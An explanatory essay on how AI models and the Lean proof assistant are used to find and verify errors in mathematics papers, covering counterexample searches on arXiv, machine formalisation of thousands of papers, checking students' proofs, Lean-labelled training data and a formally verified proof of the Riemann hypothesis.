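When a model flags a step in a research paper as wrong, someone has to find out whether it is wrong or the model lacks background knowledge that specialists take for granted. In October 2026, researchers at MathArena, the platform behind the USAMO jury, published a study of reported errors that are easier to check. They had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv, a website where mathematicians post papers without peer review, and search for explicit counterexamples. A counterexample is a case that meets all of a theorem's conditions but not its conclusion.

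Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich and one of the five researchers, gives the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026):

| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: a literal gap, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
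| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Three invented theorems show how the categories differ. "Every whole number is a product of primes" fails for 0, but readers know the author means numbers from 2 upwards, so this is an edge case. "If p is prime, then p² − 1 is divisible by 24" fails for 2 and 3, a minor error the author can fix by requiring p to be greater than 3. "Every n above 1 that divides 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 is prime" fails for 341 and infinitely many other numbers, so excluding a few exceptions would not fix it. A paper built on this claim would have a major error.

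The search found counterexamples in almost two-thirds of the earlier papers, but in about nine in ten of those papers the problems were only edge cases or minor errors. Thirty-nine papers had major errors.

### Why a counterexample is easier to trust

A reader can check the counterexample 341 with a little arithmetic. Since 2¹⁰ = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2¹⁰ by 341 leaves remainder 1. The same is therefore true of 2³⁴⁰ = (2¹⁰)³⁴. So 341 divides 2³⁴⁰ − 1, but 341 = 11 × 31 is not prime. The reader doesn't need to read the paper's proof or know how the model found the number. Given only the model's claim that the proof was invalid, the reader would have had to follow the argument up to the disputed step.

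The mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) makes the same point about time in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*. He needs only minutes to check a claim that a lemma fails for n = 2, but certifying every proof in a paper could take him weeks.

In research mathematics, a counterexample may be an infinite group or a strange surface, and confirming that it meets every condition can require its own proof. Someone also has to decide which conditions the author intended. On question 10 of First Proof, for example, a matrix with a zero on its diagonal was a counterexample to the claim as written, but the experts' convention excluded it. Gehrunger writes that each counterexample was verified and classified by severity, but doesn't say whether people or a model did this. Who did it matters most for the boundaries between the categories, which depend on judgments about what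 the author meant.

The method also misses some kinds of error. The argument about groups of order 12 has a false lemma but a true conclusion, so a search for counterexamples to the theorem would find nothing. A counterexample can refute only a claim about every case. To refute a claim that some object exists, a model would have to prove that none does. The model can also fail to find a counterexample to a false theorem, so papers in which it found none may still contain serious errors.

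### Why recent papers had fewer errors

The share of papers with major errors fell from 6% to 1.5%. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 recent papers would have had major errors, but only two did. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, though with so few cases the true recent rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already checked their papers with a model and fixed the errors it found. Many colleagues have told him privately that they do this before posting. He also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. More than a quarter of the papers posted in August and September acknowledged the use of AI.

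The drop in each category fits the first explanation. Major errors fell by about three-quarters, minor errors by about half and edge cases by about a fifth, as we would expect if authors are more likely to fix serious mistakes than harmless ones.

The model's difficulty with AI-generated arguments probably can't explain the whole change. A false theorem has the same counterexamples whoever wrote its proof, although a persuasive proof might make the model less likely to look in the right place. If the model had found nothing in a quarter of the recent papers because AI had written them, and the other papers were like the earlier ones, the search would still have found counterexamples in about 48% of the recent papers, but it found them in only 39%. However, authors may have used AI more often than they acknowledged, in which case this difficulty could explain more of the change.

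Models may also help authors write fewer false theorems in the first place. Researchers could help separate these causes by comparing papers that acknowledge AI use with those that don't, and by searching for errors in drafts from before authors ran their own checks.

### Five flags in a few dozen papers

Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. It reported mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself.

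One was Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, whose last section contains a calculation he had long doubted. GPT-5.6 Sol found that the proof of Theorem 17 incorrectly described the kernels of certain maps (which elements each map sends to the same place). His co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. According to the model's output, the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description, and Castillo-Ramirez also believes it is true. If it is, a search for counterexamples to the theorem would have missed this error. In some other cases, the model produced counterexamples to the stated theorems.

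Five correct reports out of five is encouraging, but the sample is small. A model that is wrong in about 45% of such reports would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many errors the model missed in the other papers, and he points out that a search that finds nothing is far from certifying that a paper is correct. His results therefore support using a model to suggest errors for a mathematician to check, but they don't show how safe it is to rely on a paper in which the model found no errors.

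### Translating papers into Lean

A check in Lean doesn't depend on a model's reading of the argument. Castillo-Ramirez considers it too slow and expensive to formalise every paper, but formalisation has quickly become faster. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) uses an old rule of thumb of 40 hours to formalise a textbook page and supposes that a research page takes 20 times as long. At that rate, a 166-page paper from OpenAI would have taken 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it the estimate would be more than 6,000 hours.

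In December 2026, Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, a collection of machine-written Lean versions of papers in mathematics and computer science. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* cites an outside count of 27,939 papers and names Gemini 4 as one of the models that translated them.

According to miho's Czech summary, *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, the AI reports the main results of about 4% of papers as refuted. Another 75% or so drew smaller objections, including remarks about differences in wording. One paper marked as containing errors, from the *Journal of Modern Dynamics*, states that certain averages approach 1. The AI's report gives a case in which their real part stays at 1/2, which keeps them at least 1/2 away from 1. If the case meets the paper's conditions, the claim is false. The report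 proposes a repair for this error, but none for several others it lists.

Most of these reports are unconfirmed. *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese article by 新智元, counts 1,109 papers with key claims marked as refuted. According to the article, AI agents had reviewed the translations, but nobody had contacted the original authors. Google DeepMind warns that a mismatch may come from an unstated assumption, a convention or a translation mistake. The 4% therefore doesn't independently confirm MathArena's 6%, although the two figures are close.

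### Whether the formal statement matches the prose

Lean can't confirm that a formal statement means the same as the paper's theorem. Google DeepMind warns on its *Formal Papers* website that the match between the two is experimental and needs human verification.

A small difference in translation into Lean can turn a true theorem into a false one. For example, a paper might use the fact that (a − b) + b = a, which is true for all integers. If the translator declares a and b as natural numbers, the statement becomes false, because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0. 3 − 5 is then 0, so (3 − 5) + 5 is 5 instead of 3. Lean will accept a proof that the translated statement is false, and a careless reviewer might then report an error in the paper.

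The opposite mistake makes a theorem too easy to prove. If someone translates Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes into Lean but forgets to require that the two numbers be prime, Lean will accept n = 1 + (n − 1) as a proof. This proof is valid but establishes nothing about the conjecture.

Formal Papers also has difficulty with what it calls megatheorems, which are known results that nobody has yet proved in its library. The translations assume these results as axioms, and Lean cannot detect whether one is misstated. For example, an axiom that a group has a subgroup of every order that divides its own would allow Lean to accept the false proof about groups of order 12. Since the axiom contradicts the facts about A4, it would also make every statement provable. The project lists each paper's assumptions so that readers can inspect them.

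Sometimes the formal theorem is not the paper's main result, as with some of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, explains which tests AI-written Lean code needs and notes that many of OpenAI's results had not yet undergone them. According to a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not said that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that a proof "came with Lean code" could have concluded that it did.

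Mathematicians are well placed to catch such mismatches in their own papers because they know what they meant. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how mathematicians can have a leading model verify their papers in Lean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warn that doing it badly in a hurry would probably cause lasting damage.

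### Students' proofs and training labels

Checking a particular proof, and not just its theorem, requires translating every step faithfully. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks undergraduates' proofs this way. A student types a proof or uploads a photograph of a handwritten one. Language models split it into small statements, translate these into Lean and try to prove each assertion from what came before. The system marks an assertion green if Lean accepts it and yellow if it doesn't.

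The models must not repair the student's argument while translating it. If a student divides by a number that might be zero and the model adds the missing condition, Lean will accept a proof the student did not write. LeanSide therefore translates each formal step back into ordinary language so the student can compare it with the original.

This helps to expose bad translations, but a yellow mark still doesn't always indicate an error. The translation may be wrong, or the model may have failed to formally prove a true step. A green mark doesn't guarantee a good answer either, because a lecturer may require an intermediate step that Lean doesn't need. LeanSide therefore also warns about large jumps.

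Failed translations can also corrupt training data. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built a training set by having a model write proofs in both prose and Lean, then using Lean to help label the steps. The model couldn't see Lean's error messages, because it could have used them to fix mistakes that were meant to serve as examples. When Lean rejected a step, a second model judged whether the mathematics was wrong or only the code.

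Lean's acceptances were much more reliable labels than its rejections. Before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 reviewed 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only one of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that most often came from the code, such as relying on Lean's automatic tools for a step they could not prove.

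After training on the remaining proofs, the small model Qwen3-4B labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of the test proofs, up from 48.2%. When trained instead on PRM800K, a collection of solutions whose steps were labelled by people, it reached 60.3%. The test labels came from the same process as the first model's training labels, so some of this advantage may come from learning patterns specific to that process. The experts' labels in *Hard2Verify* allow a more independent comparison. On whole solutions from that benchmark, the judge trained with Lean had a balanced accuracy of 72.8%, against 63.1% for the judge trained on PRM800K.

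On ProcessBench, another collection of solutions, however, the judge trained on PRM800K scored higher than the one trained with Lean, 83.0 to 74.9. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while Lean rejects any step that the code doesn't justify. A judge trained with Lean may therefore learn a stricter standard than human readers apply.

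### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2, and it has important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that the prose draft was 250,000 pages long and that Alpöge chose to release 17 million lines of Lean code instead of publishing the draft. Cutts estimates that reading the code would take one person more than 13 working years.

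A model could read the code faster, but its errors would add up. A model that wrongly objected to one line in a million would still raise about 17 false objections, and a single missed error could invalidate the whole proof. Lean's kernel doesn't become less reliable as a proof gets longer. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that an independently written kernel accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and assumed no unproved megatheorems.

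People still had to check that the code proved the right theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they did this. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines to know what they proved.

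The kernel could contain a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that year saw a short spike of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. The communities therefore ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these, including Breitner's own con-leche, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is consistent. All this leaves very little room for doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

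DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed its proof. They also say that a basic weakness of automated proving is specification, the question of exactly what a program has checked. This second objection is weak for the Riemann hypothesis, because specialists had already examined its formal statement, but much stronger for the thousands of theorems in Formal Papers, where a model wrote the formal statements and the authors have yet to see them.
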